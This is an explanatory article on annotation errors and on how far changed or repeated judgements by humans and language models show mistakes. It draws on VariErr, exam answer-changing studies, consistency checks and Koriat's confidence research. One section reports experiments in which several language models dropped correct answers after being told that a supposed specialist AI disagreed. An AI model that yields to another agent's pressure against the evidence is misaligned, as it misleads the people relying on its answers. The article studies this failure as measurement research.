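Annotators and their peers can reach opposite verdicts on the same explanation, as they did for one pair of sentences. The first sentence was "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility." The second was that these students will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 2 thought the second sentence followed, because savouring something implies delight, and later upheld this explanation, but two of the three peers rejected it. Annotator 1 had chosen "neither", because the first sentence doesn't make clear whether the students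 will be delighted. Annotator 1 later rejected this explanation, but two of the three peers accepted it.

The two kinds of judgement still overlap far more than they would by chance. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels from fewest to most yes votes from peers. Of the first 100 labels, 47 had been rejected by their own authors, compared with about 15 in a random ordering. A ranking based on the language model GPT-4's scores for the same explanations had 46 such labels in its first 100. At least one author therefore still supported more than half of the labels with the least support from peers.

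Agreement between annotators (where 1 is perfect) also rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels rejected by the annotators who gave them, and to 0.69 when they removed labels rejected by peers. The second rise is weak evidence that the removed labels were wrong, because removing labels that most other annotators reject usually increases agreement, even if some of those labels were right.

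### Giving both rounds to language models

Two rounds of human annotation are expensive. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2026) tried the same procedure with language models replacing all the human annotators. They used one small and one large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families, on the same 500 pairs.

In the first round, each model wrote as many different explanations as it could for each of the three possible labels. The models could decline to explain a label that made no sense, but they rarely did. Three of the four explained all three labels for every pair, while the human annotators together had used an average of 1.76 labels per pair. In the second round, each model scored its own explanations from 0 to 1 under three conditions: seeing one explanation at a time, all of its own explanations for the pair, or those of all four models. A label counted as an error if all its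 explanations scored below a threshold.

In VariErr, a human annotator who rejected an explanation had once chosen the label it supported, so the rejection was a change of mind. The language models, by contrast, wrote arguments for nearly every label because the researchers asked them to, so a low score could simply mean that the model would never have chosen that label itself.

The thresholds also affect what counts as an error. Zuo and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model and setting, from 0.2 to 0.9, based on which value best matched human labels. When each model could see all of its own explanations, a label that scored 0.5 passed for the small Llama model, whose threshold was 0.2, but failed for the large Qwen model, whose threshold was 0.7. The human labels were for the same 500 pairs, so the models' surviving labels resemble them partly because the thresholds were chosen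 to match them.

Even in their most lenient setting, scoring explanations one at a time, the models discarded an average of 16.8 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for the human authors. They were also poor at finding the labels that human authors had rejected. The best result came from the large Llama model when it could see all four models' explanations. In that setting, 31 of the 100 labels it ranked as most doubtful were human-identified errors. The small models did about as well as a random ordering.

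Zuo and colleagues then tested whether removing suspected errors improved training data. They trained two small language models on the VariErr labels and measured how well these could predict the answers that 100 people had given to other sentence pairs. For one model, BERT, removing the errors that human authors had identified lowered its score for predicting the right labels from 0.58 to 0.55, while removing those that language models had identified raised it to between 0.59 and 0.64. But a second measure, of how closely the predicted mix of answers matched the real mix, did not improve over the original data when any of the 12 sets of model-identified errors was removed, and it worsened more when the human-identified errors were removed.

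Zuo and colleagues take the results as a sign that language models can detect errors effectively, but the test is at best indirect evidence for this. Training data scores better on the test when it matches what a crowd would say, including the crowd's mistakes. An annotator may rightly withdraw a label after noticing that they misread the sentence. If many people in the crowd misread it the same way, removing that label will make the predictions worse.

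### A shared standard and a personal standard

To apply their two definitions of error, one shared and one personal, to the VariErr data, Chew and colleagues needed a way to code each one. For the shared standard, they took the consensus label for each item to be the one whose explanations had received the most yes votes in total. Their error indicator for annotator i on item j is:

Zᵢⱼ = 1 if Yᵢⱼ ≠ μⱼ, and 0 otherwise

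where Yᵢⱼ is the label that the annotator gave and μⱼ is the consensus label. For the personal standard, they replaced μⱼ with μᵢⱼ, the label that this annotator stands by on review. In practice, the indicator is 1 if the annotator later rejected their own explanation and 0 if they upheld it.

They also created a second version of the shared indicator that takes into account the annotator's later view of the explanation. This version also assigns an error to an annotator who gave the consensus label but later rejected their own explanation for it. The table applies all three codings to the sentences about human misery, for which the consensus label was "neither".

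| Annotator | First label | Own explanation on review | Shared standard | Shared, adjusted for explanation | Personal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | Rejected | No error | Error | Error |
| 2 | Follows | Upheld | Error | Error | No error |
| 3 | Neither | Upheld | No error | No error | No error |
| 4 | Contradiction | Rejected | Error | No error | Error |

The adjusted coding records no error for Annotator 4, even though this annotator gave a label that differed from the consensus and later rejected the reason for it, which looks like the clearest mistake of the four. The two shared codings give opposite results whenever an annotator rejects their own explanation. Some of the variation between them therefore comes from the definitions and not from the annotators, although Chew and colleagues treat the codings as repeated measurements of the same thing.

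The personal standard has a different problem. It gives annotators 1 and 4 an error each because both changed their minds, even though they moved in different directions. Annotator 4 went from "contradiction" to accepting the explanations for "neither", the consensus label. Annotator 1 started with the consensus label and later accepted the explanation for "follows". Annotator 1 may have misunderstood the sentence at first, or may have been persuaded by a wrong argument from annotator 2 about savouring, and the record would be the same in both cases.

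This happens because each annotator reviewed their own explanations only once. Suppose someone rejects 10 of their 100 explanations. They may have made 10 mistakes in the first round and caught them all, or they may have made none and wrongly rejected 10 good explanations because they were tired. Chew and colleagues' model of personal errors has no separate term for variation from one occasion to the next, because estimating it would require repeated reviews. Any inconsistency in the review is therefore mixed in with the rest of the unexplained variation.

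There is some evidence that rejections depended heavily on who was judging in the second round. Chew and colleagues also analysed all four annotators' judgements of all the explanations, and estimated how much acceptance depended on the writer and on the judge. A typical judge accepted a typical explanation about 91 percent of the time. That rate falls to about 76 percent for a judge one standard deviation stricter than average, but only to about 89 percent for a writer one standard deviation worse than average. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that an annotator who rejected many of their own labels may have been a strict judge in the second round rather than a careless labeller in the first.

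## Why does a changed judgement usually tell more than an unchanged one?

If a coder marks a document "yes" in March and "no" in June, one of those labels must be wrong, provided that the document and instructions are the same and only one answer can be right. If the coder says "yes" both times, both labels could be right or both could be wrong, so the repeat doesn't show whether the coder made a mistake.

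The same logic applies to two raters. The ten disputed documents rule out the student and the model both being more than 95 percent accurate. If they had agreed on all 100, they could both have had any accuracy from zero to 100 percent. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build alarms for AI systems that grade other AI systems. The alarms need only the number of times each grader gave each label. For example, if one grader marks 70 of 100 answers as correct and another marks only 40, they must disagree on at least 30 answers, so at least one of them has made 15 or more mistakes. If both graders are required to be 90 percent accurate, at least one has failed, but the counts don't show which. If the alarm doesn't go off, both graders could still be inaccurate.

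### Finding errors in answers that nobody can grade

A contradiction can also involve two different questions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of answers that couldn't all be right. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, we know before the tournament starts that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but we don't know which one.

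Their general method is to find questions whose true answers must be related in some known way, and then check whether the model's answers are related in that way too. They tried it in three areas where individual answers are hard to grade:

- **Chess.** Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Fluri and colleagues gave it 200,000 positions in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.6 percent of them, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In another position, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move, then cut the chance to zero once Black had made that move.
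- **Forecasting.** GPT-4, a leading model at the time, gave an event and its opposite probabilities that missed 100 percent by more than 20 points in 11 percent of cases. Rewording a question moved its forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5 percent of cases.
- **Law.** In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 denied bail to a suspect but would have granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse criminal record.

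Asking the same question again is the simplest check of this kind, but it can miss many inconsistencies. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT models the same forecasting questions four times in identical words, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies they had found by rewording the questions. A reassessor could therefore learn more from a reworded item than from an exact copy, but the new wording must mean the same thing, or both answers may be correct.

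Passing these checks doesn't show that a model is right. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out that a forecaster who answers "50 percent" to everything would pass several of them. They tested a range of language models on ten kinds of check and compared the results with the models' accuracy once the outcomes were known. More consistent models were usually more accurate, partly because better models tend to do well at both, but the strength of the relationship varied widely between checks and between sources of questions. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on those from news articles. For the check on events and their opposites, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

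Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The forecasts improved on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more accurate. Contradictions are useful for finding errors, but a rater can remove them without correcting the errors.

### How much more a revision tells

When a reassessment contradicts a first rating, either one could be wrong. To work out which is more likely, we need the probability *q* that a reassessment keeps a correct first rating and the probability *r* that it repeats a wrong one.

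Suppose a human and a model disagree on 200 yes-or-no items, and the human was right on 100 of them. The human then judges all 200 again, with *q* = 0.97 and *r* = 0.80. These values are only for illustration.

| | Human repeats the first rating | Human revises it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating was right | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| First rating was wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 177 | 23 | 200 |

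Before the reassessment, the human's first rating was equally likely to be right or wrong. Of the 23 revisions, 20 correct a mistake, so a rating that the human revised was 87 percent likely to be wrong. Of the 177 repeats, 97 are right, so a rating that the human repeated was only 55 percent likely to be right.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem and is easiest to write with odds. A wrong first rating leads to a revision with probability 1 − *r*, and a right one with probability 1 − *q*. Therefore:

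odds that the first rating was wrong, after a revision = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − q)

odds that the first rating was right, after a repeat = odds before × q / r

These multipliers are called likelihood ratios. In the example, the ratio for a revision is 0.20 / 0.03, or about 6.7, and the ratio for a repeat is 0.97 / 0.80, or about 1.2. A repeat is weak evidence because this person usually repeats a rating whether it was right or wrong. They may repeat a wrong rating because they misread the instructions the same way both times.

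### When the asymmetry disappears

As long as *q* is larger than *r*, a revision is stronger evidence than a repeat whenever *q* + *r* is more than 1. This follows from comparing the two likelihood ratios:

(1 − r) / (1 − q) > q / r exactly when (q − r)(q + r − 1) > 0

People who judge their own work again usually meet this condition, because they keep most of their right answers and repeat many of their wrong ones. If *q* and *r* are equal, neither a changed judgement nor an unchanged one is evidence about whether the first judgement was right.

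The asymmetry disappears when the second rating is fully independent of the first. Suppose a new rater judges yes-or-no items without seeing the first ratings, makes mistakes unrelated to the first rater's, and is right with probability *s* whatever the true answer. The new rater repeats a right rating only when they are also right, so *q* = *s*, and repeats a wrong rating only when they are also wrong, so *r* = 1 − *s*. Both likelihood ratios are then *s* / (1 − *s*), so an unchanged rating is as strong evidence that the first rating was right as a changed one is that it was wrong.

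Our final confidence also depends on the accuracy of the first ratings, which is 80 percent in the next table.

| Who looks again | Chance the first rating was wrong, after a revision | Chance the first rating was right, after a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, with q = 0.97 and r = 0.80 | 63% | 83% |
| An independent rater, 80% accurate | 50% | 94% |
| An independent rater, 90% accurate | 69% | 97% |

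When two equally accurate and independent raters disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a changed rating leaves the first with a 50:50 chance of being correct. When they agree, both are probably right. If the second rater is 90 percent accurate, agreement raises the chance that the first rating was right from 80 to 97 percent. If the original rater gives the same rating again, the chance rises only to 83 percent. Agreement from a real second rater usually has an effect between these two, because the raters share some mistakes.

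### From revisions to errors

The share of ratings that people revise can be much smaller than the share they got wrong. In the example with 200 disputed items, the human revised 23 ratings, or 11.5 percent, but 100 of their first ratings were wrong. Under the one-sided rule, 23 items would count as human errors and the rest would stay undecided. Under the symmetric rule, 23 would count as human errors and 177 as model errors, although each rater had made 100 errors.

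If we know *q* and *r*, we can correct for this. Let *h* be the share of disputed items on which the human's first rating was wrong, and *c* the share that the human revises. Revisions come from wrong ratings that the human corrects and right ratings that the human abandons:

c = h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − q)

Solving for *h* gives:

h = (c − 1 + q) / (q − r)

With *c* = 0.115, this gives 0.085 / 0.17, or 50 percent. But the answer depends heavily on *q* and *r*. The cases below would all produce the same revision rate of 11.5 percent.

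| q | r | Share of first ratings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 0.97 | 0.70 | 31% |
| 0.97 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.97 | 0.85 | 71% |

Epidemiologists have used an equivalent formula since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here, a revision counts as a positive test for error. The test's sensitivity, the share of wrong ratings it detects, is 1 − *r*, and its specificity is *q*. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies the formula to an AI judge that finds only about a fifth of the faults in other AI systems' work. If such a judge reports a fault in one case out of ten, the true rate could be 29 to 56 percent, though the paper gives this range only as a rough illustration.

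### Estimating q and r

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to correct AI judges' scores. It estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a separate set of items with trusted human labels. Researchers could do the same for reassessments by mixing items with known answers into the set that the human re-rates. On these items, they could estimate *q* as the share of right first ratings that the human keeps, and *r* as the share of wrong ones that the human repeats. The known items don't need to contain the same proportion of mistakes as the disputed ones, but *q* and *r* must be the same for both.

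This takes a lot of known items. If the human is 95 percent accurate on them, researchers need about 2,000 to find 100 wrong first ratings. Even then, the result can be very imprecise. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the approximate variance of the estimate, rewritten for reassessments, is:

[c(1 − c)/n + (1 − h)² q(1 − q)/m₁ + h² r(1 − r)/m₂] / (q − r)²

where *n* is the number of disputed items, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of known items that the human first got right and wrong. With 200 disputed items and 100 known items of each kind, the example's estimate of 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 14 to 86 percent. The main reason is the small denominator: *q* − *r* is only 0.17, and dividing by its square multiplies the variance by about 35.

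If someone can verify the disputed items, checking a random 100 of them would give an interval of about 40 to 60 percent without the formula. Lee and colleagues compare correcting an AI judge's scores with checking answers directly. When the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, correction can outperform direct checking only if the quantity equivalent to *q* − *r* is at least about 0.71, even with unlimited AI judgements. The correction is therefore most useful when researchers can verify some items but not the disputed ones.

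But disputed items are probably harder on average than the others, so a person may be more likely to abandon a right answer on them. If *q* were 0.97 on the known items but 0.90 on the disputed ones, researchers would estimate that the human was wrong on half of the disputed items when the true figure was 15 percent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this kind of mismatch can reverse a conclusion. Fiedler had AI judges grade two language models' answers to the same exam questions. For biology answers, the quantity equivalent to *q* − *r* was 0.09 when one judge graded the first model and 0.38 when it graded the second. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers produced a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison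 worse than the uncorrected one.

Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on one set of data hold for another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of comments from peer reviews made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 87 percent and its specificity 97 percent, so the denominator was 0.84, well above zero. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human comments, a kind missing from the 164. They call the assumption that the rates still held "plausible but untested".

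Very small sets of known items can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected estimates of how often AI systems recommended products that weren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The same would happen with reassessments if the human revised fewer ratings than the estimated *q* predicted they would revise by mistake.

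### What exam candidates' changes show

Exams are a good test of whether revisions usually correct mistakes, because they have answer keys. The evidence mostly suggests that changing an answer helps more often than it hurts, although many students believe they should stick with their first answer.

Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, studied 27,830 people taking a US medical licensing exam. In a one-hour block of 40 to 45 questions, the average candidate went back to 16 and changed about 1.4 of those answers. Bauer, Kopp and Fischer (2007), in *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, asked 79 medical students in Munich to mark every change they made in a 78-question exam. *Beyond the Bubble* reports a smaller study in which students revised 46 of 840 answers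 when given a chance to answer again.

| | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | Right to wrong | First answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam, about 38,000 changes | 43% | 28% | 29% | 71% |
| Munich exam, 323 changes | 48% | 30% | 22% | 78% |
| *Beyond the Bubble*, 46 changes | 50% | 33% | 17% | 83% |

In all three studies, most changed answers had been wrong at first, but many of the new answers were wrong too. On the licensing exam, 71 percent of the changed answers were originally wrong, but only 43 percent were right after the change. When an item has more than two possible answers, a revision can therefore be good evidence that the first rating was wrong but poor evidence that the new one is right.

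The Munich results also give a rough estimate of both likelihood ratios. Students' final scores averaged 52.4 out of 78, and their changes had gained them a little over one point, so about 66 percent of their first answers were right. They changed about 12 percent of their wrong answers and 1.6 percent of their right ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 7.6 for a change and about 1.1 for an unchanged answer. Overall, 34 percent of first answers were wrong, compared with about 80 percent of those that students changed. The answers they left alone were right 68 percent of the time, only slightly above the overall 66 percent.

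Other exam studies also find that changes help on average. ETS, the company that runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, studied more than 8,000 test takers. Its *your first instinct may not always be correct on multiple choice* reports that about 72 percent gained from changing answers in the quantitative section and 77 percent in the verbal section. *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review* also concludes that most studies find a benefit. In 2011, van der Linden and two colleagues reported that changing answers was harmful, but they later retracted the result because of an error in their analysis, according to Ouyang and colleagues.

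However, exam candidates choose which answers to change, and they may change one only when they are fairly sure. The unchanged answers include many that they never looked at again. So we can't infer from these studies what would happen if someone had to judge every item a second time.

An experiment with true-or-false questions suggests that the results could be quite different. *From a Measure of Confidence* describes 41 students who answered 60 questions and later answered them all again. They changed 20 percent of their answers, compared with about 5 percent in the Munich exam. Their average confidence in the answers they later changed had been 68 percent. If that confidence was well calibrated, only about a third of those answers had been wrong, and most of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

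Going back repeatedly may not help either. Bauer and colleagues found that when students in Munich changed an answer more than once, 78 percent of the further changes replaced one wrong answer with another. There were only 27 further changes, but the result fits the researchers' suggestion that students were mostly guessing by then.

### When language models change their answers

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions with known answers. They asked each question again in different forms, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered. They then checked how the consistency of the answers related to whether the original answer was right.

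| | Consistent answers | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer was right | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Original answer was wrong | 1,213 | 801 |

About 93 percent of the right answers were consistent, but so were 60 percent of the wrong ones. If we treat consistency as a repeat and inconsistency as a revision, the likelihood ratio is about 5.3 in favour of the answer being wrong for a revision, and 1.5 in favour of it being right for a repeat. Inconsistency was again the stronger evidence. Even so, two-thirds of the inconsistent answers were right, because the models were right 91 percent of the time overall.

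Consistent mistakes are a serious problem for anyone who uses consistency to decide which answers to trust. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate by about a third but leave most of the mistakes in place. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a more worrying pattern from a medical case study, in which models that were more consistent with themselves were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had identified, even after the researchers allowed for scores on standard tests.

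*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, November 2026) directly tested whether models' revisions correct mistakes. Tang and Lin used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence. After a model had answered, they asked it to reconsider in three separate conditions. In the first, they gave it no new information. In the second, they told it that another AI assistant had given the opposite answer. In the third, they added that this assistant specialised in the subject. The assistant never gave reasons.

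Whether revisions help depends on how accurate the model was at first. If a share *a* of its first answers were right, revising raises its accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it spoils:

(1 − a)(1 − r) > a(1 − q), or equivalently (1 − r) / (1 − q) > a / (1 − a)

The left side of the second version is the likelihood ratio for a revision, and the right side is the odds that a first answer was right. If a model starts at 90 percent accuracy, its revisions will lower its accuracy unless it is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

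The next table gives the results when the models believed that a specialist disagreed with them. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, answered only 250 questions, with somewhat different instructions.

| | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Likelihood ratio for a revision | Ratio needed to break even | Revisions that replaced a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | 16% |
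| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | 57% |

Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so a revision was always some evidence of a mistake. But for the five models that answered the full set, that evidence was never strong enough to conclude that the first answer was wrong. Of their 1,887 revisions, 1,322 (70 percent) changed a right answer, and all five models became less accurate, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points.

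Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to pass the break-even point, but it changed just seven answers, so its result is weak evidence that newer models revise well. Tang and Lin tested three other recent models on the same smaller set, and all three lost accuracy. GPT-5.6-terra, for instance, changed 12.6 percent of its right answers and 22.2 percent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 8.8 points.

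Models also made bad revisions without pressure from a supposed expert. When simply asked to reconsider, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5.7 percent of its right answers and 5.2 percent of its wrong ones, so its revisions were no evidence of a mistake. Mistral 7B, by contrast, changed 2.7 percent of its right answers and 16.7 percent of its wrong ones, which made it about six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The value of a revision as evidence has to be measured for each rater and each way of asking.

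The probability that a changed answer was originally wrong also depends on how likely the rater was to be wrong in the first place. A third of the Munich students' first answers were wrong, so with a likelihood ratio of 7.6, an answer they changed was about 80 percent likely to have been wrong. For a rater who is right 87 percent of the time, as GPT-4o mini was, the same ratio would give a probability of only 53 percent. On disputed items where the human and the model are equally likely to be right, it would give 88 percent.

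## Is a judgement that persists more likely to be right?

A judgement that persists is usually more likely to be right, because a random slip seldom happens twice on the same item. Someone who mislabels a document after skimming it will probably read it properly next time, so a label they repeat is less likely to be a slip. But people also repeat their misunderstandings, and judging the same item repeatedly doesn't remove those.

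### Slips and stable misconceptions

Suppose a rater answers yes-or-no items and is right 77 percent of the time. If every mistake is a random slip, equally likely on any item, the rater gives two right answers with probability 0.77² and two wrong answers with probability 0.23². When the two answers match, the probability that they are right is:

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) ≈ 92%

Now suppose instead that the rater understands 80 percent of the items and answers those correctly with probability 0.95. The other 20 percent turn on a point that the rater has misunderstood, and the rater answers those correctly with probability 0.05. Overall accuracy is still 77 percent (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). But when two answers match, the probability that they are right is now:

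(0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.05²) / (0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 79.8%

| Identical answers in a row | Chance they are right if all mistakes are slips | Chance they are right with a stable misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 92% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 97% | 79.99% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | Never above 80% |

Out of 1,000 items, the rater with the misconception gets 230 wrong in the first round, 40 through slips and 190 through the misconception. In the second round, this rater repeats only two of the slips but about 180 of the errors caused by the misconception. More rounds would remove the remaining repeated slips and leave the rater consistently wrong on a fifth of the items.

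Both kinds of rater are right 77 percent of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them, but the share of answers they repeat helps. The rater who only makes slips would repeat about 65 percent of their answers, and the rater with the misconception would repeat about 90 percent. If a rater makes many mistakes but rarely changes an answer, most of those mistakes must be stable.

### When most people share the mistake

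In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), the psychologist Asher Koriat studied which answers people repeat when they answer the same questions twice. He gave 41 students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions, deliberately including many misleading ones. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50 to 100 percent, then took the whole test again after a short break.

Koriat then sorted the questions by how the students had answered them the first time. He counted a question as having a clear majority if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer. The correlations in the table run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means students tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

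| | Number of questions | Correlation between confidence and being right | Which answers students repeated more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority for the right answer | 35 | 0.47 | Right ones |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 | Little difference |
| Clear majority for the wrong answer | 13 | −0.24 | Wrong ones |

On the 13 misleading questions, students were right 23 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 69 percent. They also repeated 84 percent of their answers, compared with 80 percent on the questions that divided the class. A repeat on a misleading question was therefore evidence that the answer was wrong. In the terms of the previous section, the ratio *q*/*r* was below 1.

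Across all the questions, the students were right about 58 percent of the time and repeated 83 percent of their answers. If their mistakes had been random slips, equally likely on every question, they would have repeated only about 51 percent. If the students were equally accurate in both rounds, half of their changes went from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, so about 60 percent of their repeated answers were right. That is only two percentage points higher than for their first answers as a whole.

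That figure would probably be higher for an ordinary set of questions, because Koriat chose unusually misleading ones. On most general-knowledge questions, the common answer is also right, so confidence and repetition are both signs of accuracy. But someone without an answer key can't tell which questions are misleading.

### Koriat's self-consistency model

In Koriat, in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), the explanation is that people treat agreement among their own thoughts as a sign of truth. The model has three steps:

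1. A question brings a handful of considerations to mind, perhaps seven. They can be facts, associations or vague hunches, and each one favours one of the two answers.
2. The person chooses the answer that most of these considerations favour.
3. The person's confidence depends on how strongly the considerations agree.

For example, someone asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia may think of Sydney's size, its opera house and how often it appears in the news. All of these favour the wrong answer. If the person is asked again next month, they will think of much the same things.

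Suppose that 70 percent of the considerations a question might raise favour one answer, and that a person draws seven at random and chooses the answer most of them favour. The person will choose the first answer about 87 percent of the time. At least six of the seven will favour that answer 33 percent of the time, and the other answer only 0.4 percent of the time. Strong confidence will therefore nearly always go with the more common answer, and none of these numbers depends on whether that answer is right.

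Koriat concludes that people's confidence mainly reflects how likely they are to give the same answer again. Students' results on a set of 36 of the general-knowledge questions support this. Their average confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy and about 13 points lower than the share of answers they repeated.

The same pattern appears when people judge what they see. In Koriat, in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (2011), 39 students decided which of two irregular lines was longer, and another 41 decided which of two shapes had the larger area. Each group judged 40 pairs five times. Koriat sorted the pairs of shapes separately for each student, according to whether that student was usually right or usually wrong about them:

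| | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the student usually got right | 75% | 66% |
| Pairs the student usually got wrong | 66% | 72% |

Students were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on the pairs they usually got wrong. Asking raters how confident they are in a repeated label is therefore a poor way to find stable misconceptions.

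Students might have repeated their answers, and felt surer of them, because they remembered them. Koriat checked this by looking at confidence in the first round, when there were no earlier answers to remember. In the task with lines, first-round confidence averaged 69 points out of 100 for answers that students repeated at least twice in the next four rounds, and 60 for the others. Memory therefore can't fully explain why students were more confident in the answers they repeated.

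An older study that Koriat reanalysed made it even harder to remember earlier answers. Three students matched 84 pairs of words from unfamiliar languages with their English meanings 20 times, usually on successive days. All three were more confident, by two to six points, when they gave the answer they chose more often for that pair.

The model can't explain all of the repetition, though. If everyone drew fresh considerations from the same pool each time, people who gave the minority answer to a question would usually switch to the majority answer on the next attempt. In the general-knowledge experiment, students repeated minority answers 77 percent of the time and majority answers 86 percent of the time. The students who gave minority answers must have remembered them, or had stable views that differed from the group's.

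Bajšanski and Žauhar (2019), in *The Relationship between Consistency and Consensuality in Syllogistic Reasoning*, found a similar tendency in logic problems. People judged 24 arguments quickly, then judged them again with no time limit. They were more likely to change an answer if few others had given it than if most had. The researchers had included problems that most people get wrong, so the answers most likely to change included some correct ones. They suggest that some changes were due to chance, because different considerations came to mind the second time, rather than to better reasoning.

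### A program that always repeats itself

Some computer programs always give the same output for the same input. If such a program rates the same items twice, it will repeat every answer, including the wrong ones.

*Reliability of Machine and Human Examiners for Detection of Laryngeal Penetration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared a program of this kind with three doctors, who had more than 20 years, ten years and one year of experience. The program and the doctors judged whether any food or liquid had entered the airway in 173 X-ray videos of patients swallowing, then judged the same videos again four weeks later in a different order.

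The program gave the same verdicts in both sessions, as Kim and colleagues had expected. The two experienced doctors were highly consistent. The newest doctor was only moderately consistent, and kept 68 percent of their original "normal" verdicts.

The researchers suggest that the program may be more reliable than an inexperienced doctor. This is true if "reliable" means consistent, but the program's consistency doesn't measure its accuracy. In an earlier evaluation, the program classified about 93 percent of videos correctly. If the same rate applied here, it misclassified about 12 of the 173 videos and gave the same wrong answers four weeks later. For a program like this, *q* and *r* are both 1, so repeating an answer doesn't change the probability that it is right.

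The comparison between raters is more useful. When one doctor called a video abnormal, another doctor agreed about 87 percent of the time on average. For pairs that included the program, the average was about 86 percent, so the program agreed with the doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. But none of the videos had a verified answer, so the study can't show who was right when raters disagreed.

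There is also a general limit on what a repeat can show, which applies to people as well as programs. The answers that are both right and repeated can't outnumber the answers that were right in the first place. Therefore:

share of repeated answers that are right ≤ share of first answers that were right / share of answers repeated

The more often a rater repeats their answers, the less a repeat can raise the chance that an answer is right. For a rater who is right 80 percent of the time and repeats 95 percent of their answers, at most 84 percent of the repeated answers are right. If the rater repeats every answer, 80 percent of the repeated answers are right, the same as their overall rate.

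To learn something from a second run of such a program, researchers need a consistency check like the ones in the previous section. With the swallowing videos, they could adjust the brightness or shift the picture slightly and see whether the verdict changes.

### Why ratings persist, and what to do about it

A rater may repeat a rating because they judged the item correctly both times. Researchers hope this is the reason, but there are at least four others, and each would also lead a rater to repeat a wrong rating.

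| Reason for the repeat | What helps to remove it |
|---|---|
| The rater remembers the first answer | A long gap, a new order, many items, or items that are hard to remember |
| The rater feels committed to the first answer | Hiding the earlier rating, or asking someone else |
| The rater has a misconception that others share | A reassessor with different training, or a different kind of evidence |
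| The rater never really looked again | Requiring a new reason, and adding test items whose right answer has changed |

**Memory.** Koriat's students took the second general-knowledge test after only a short break. Their repeat rate exceeded their confidence by 13 points on that test, compared with seven on the questions about shapes. Koriat suggests that this may be because they could recall their earlier general-knowledge answers better. The four-week gap and new order in the swallowing study protect better against memory effects. But raters may learn something new during a long gap, and then a changed rating no longer reflects only how consistent they are.

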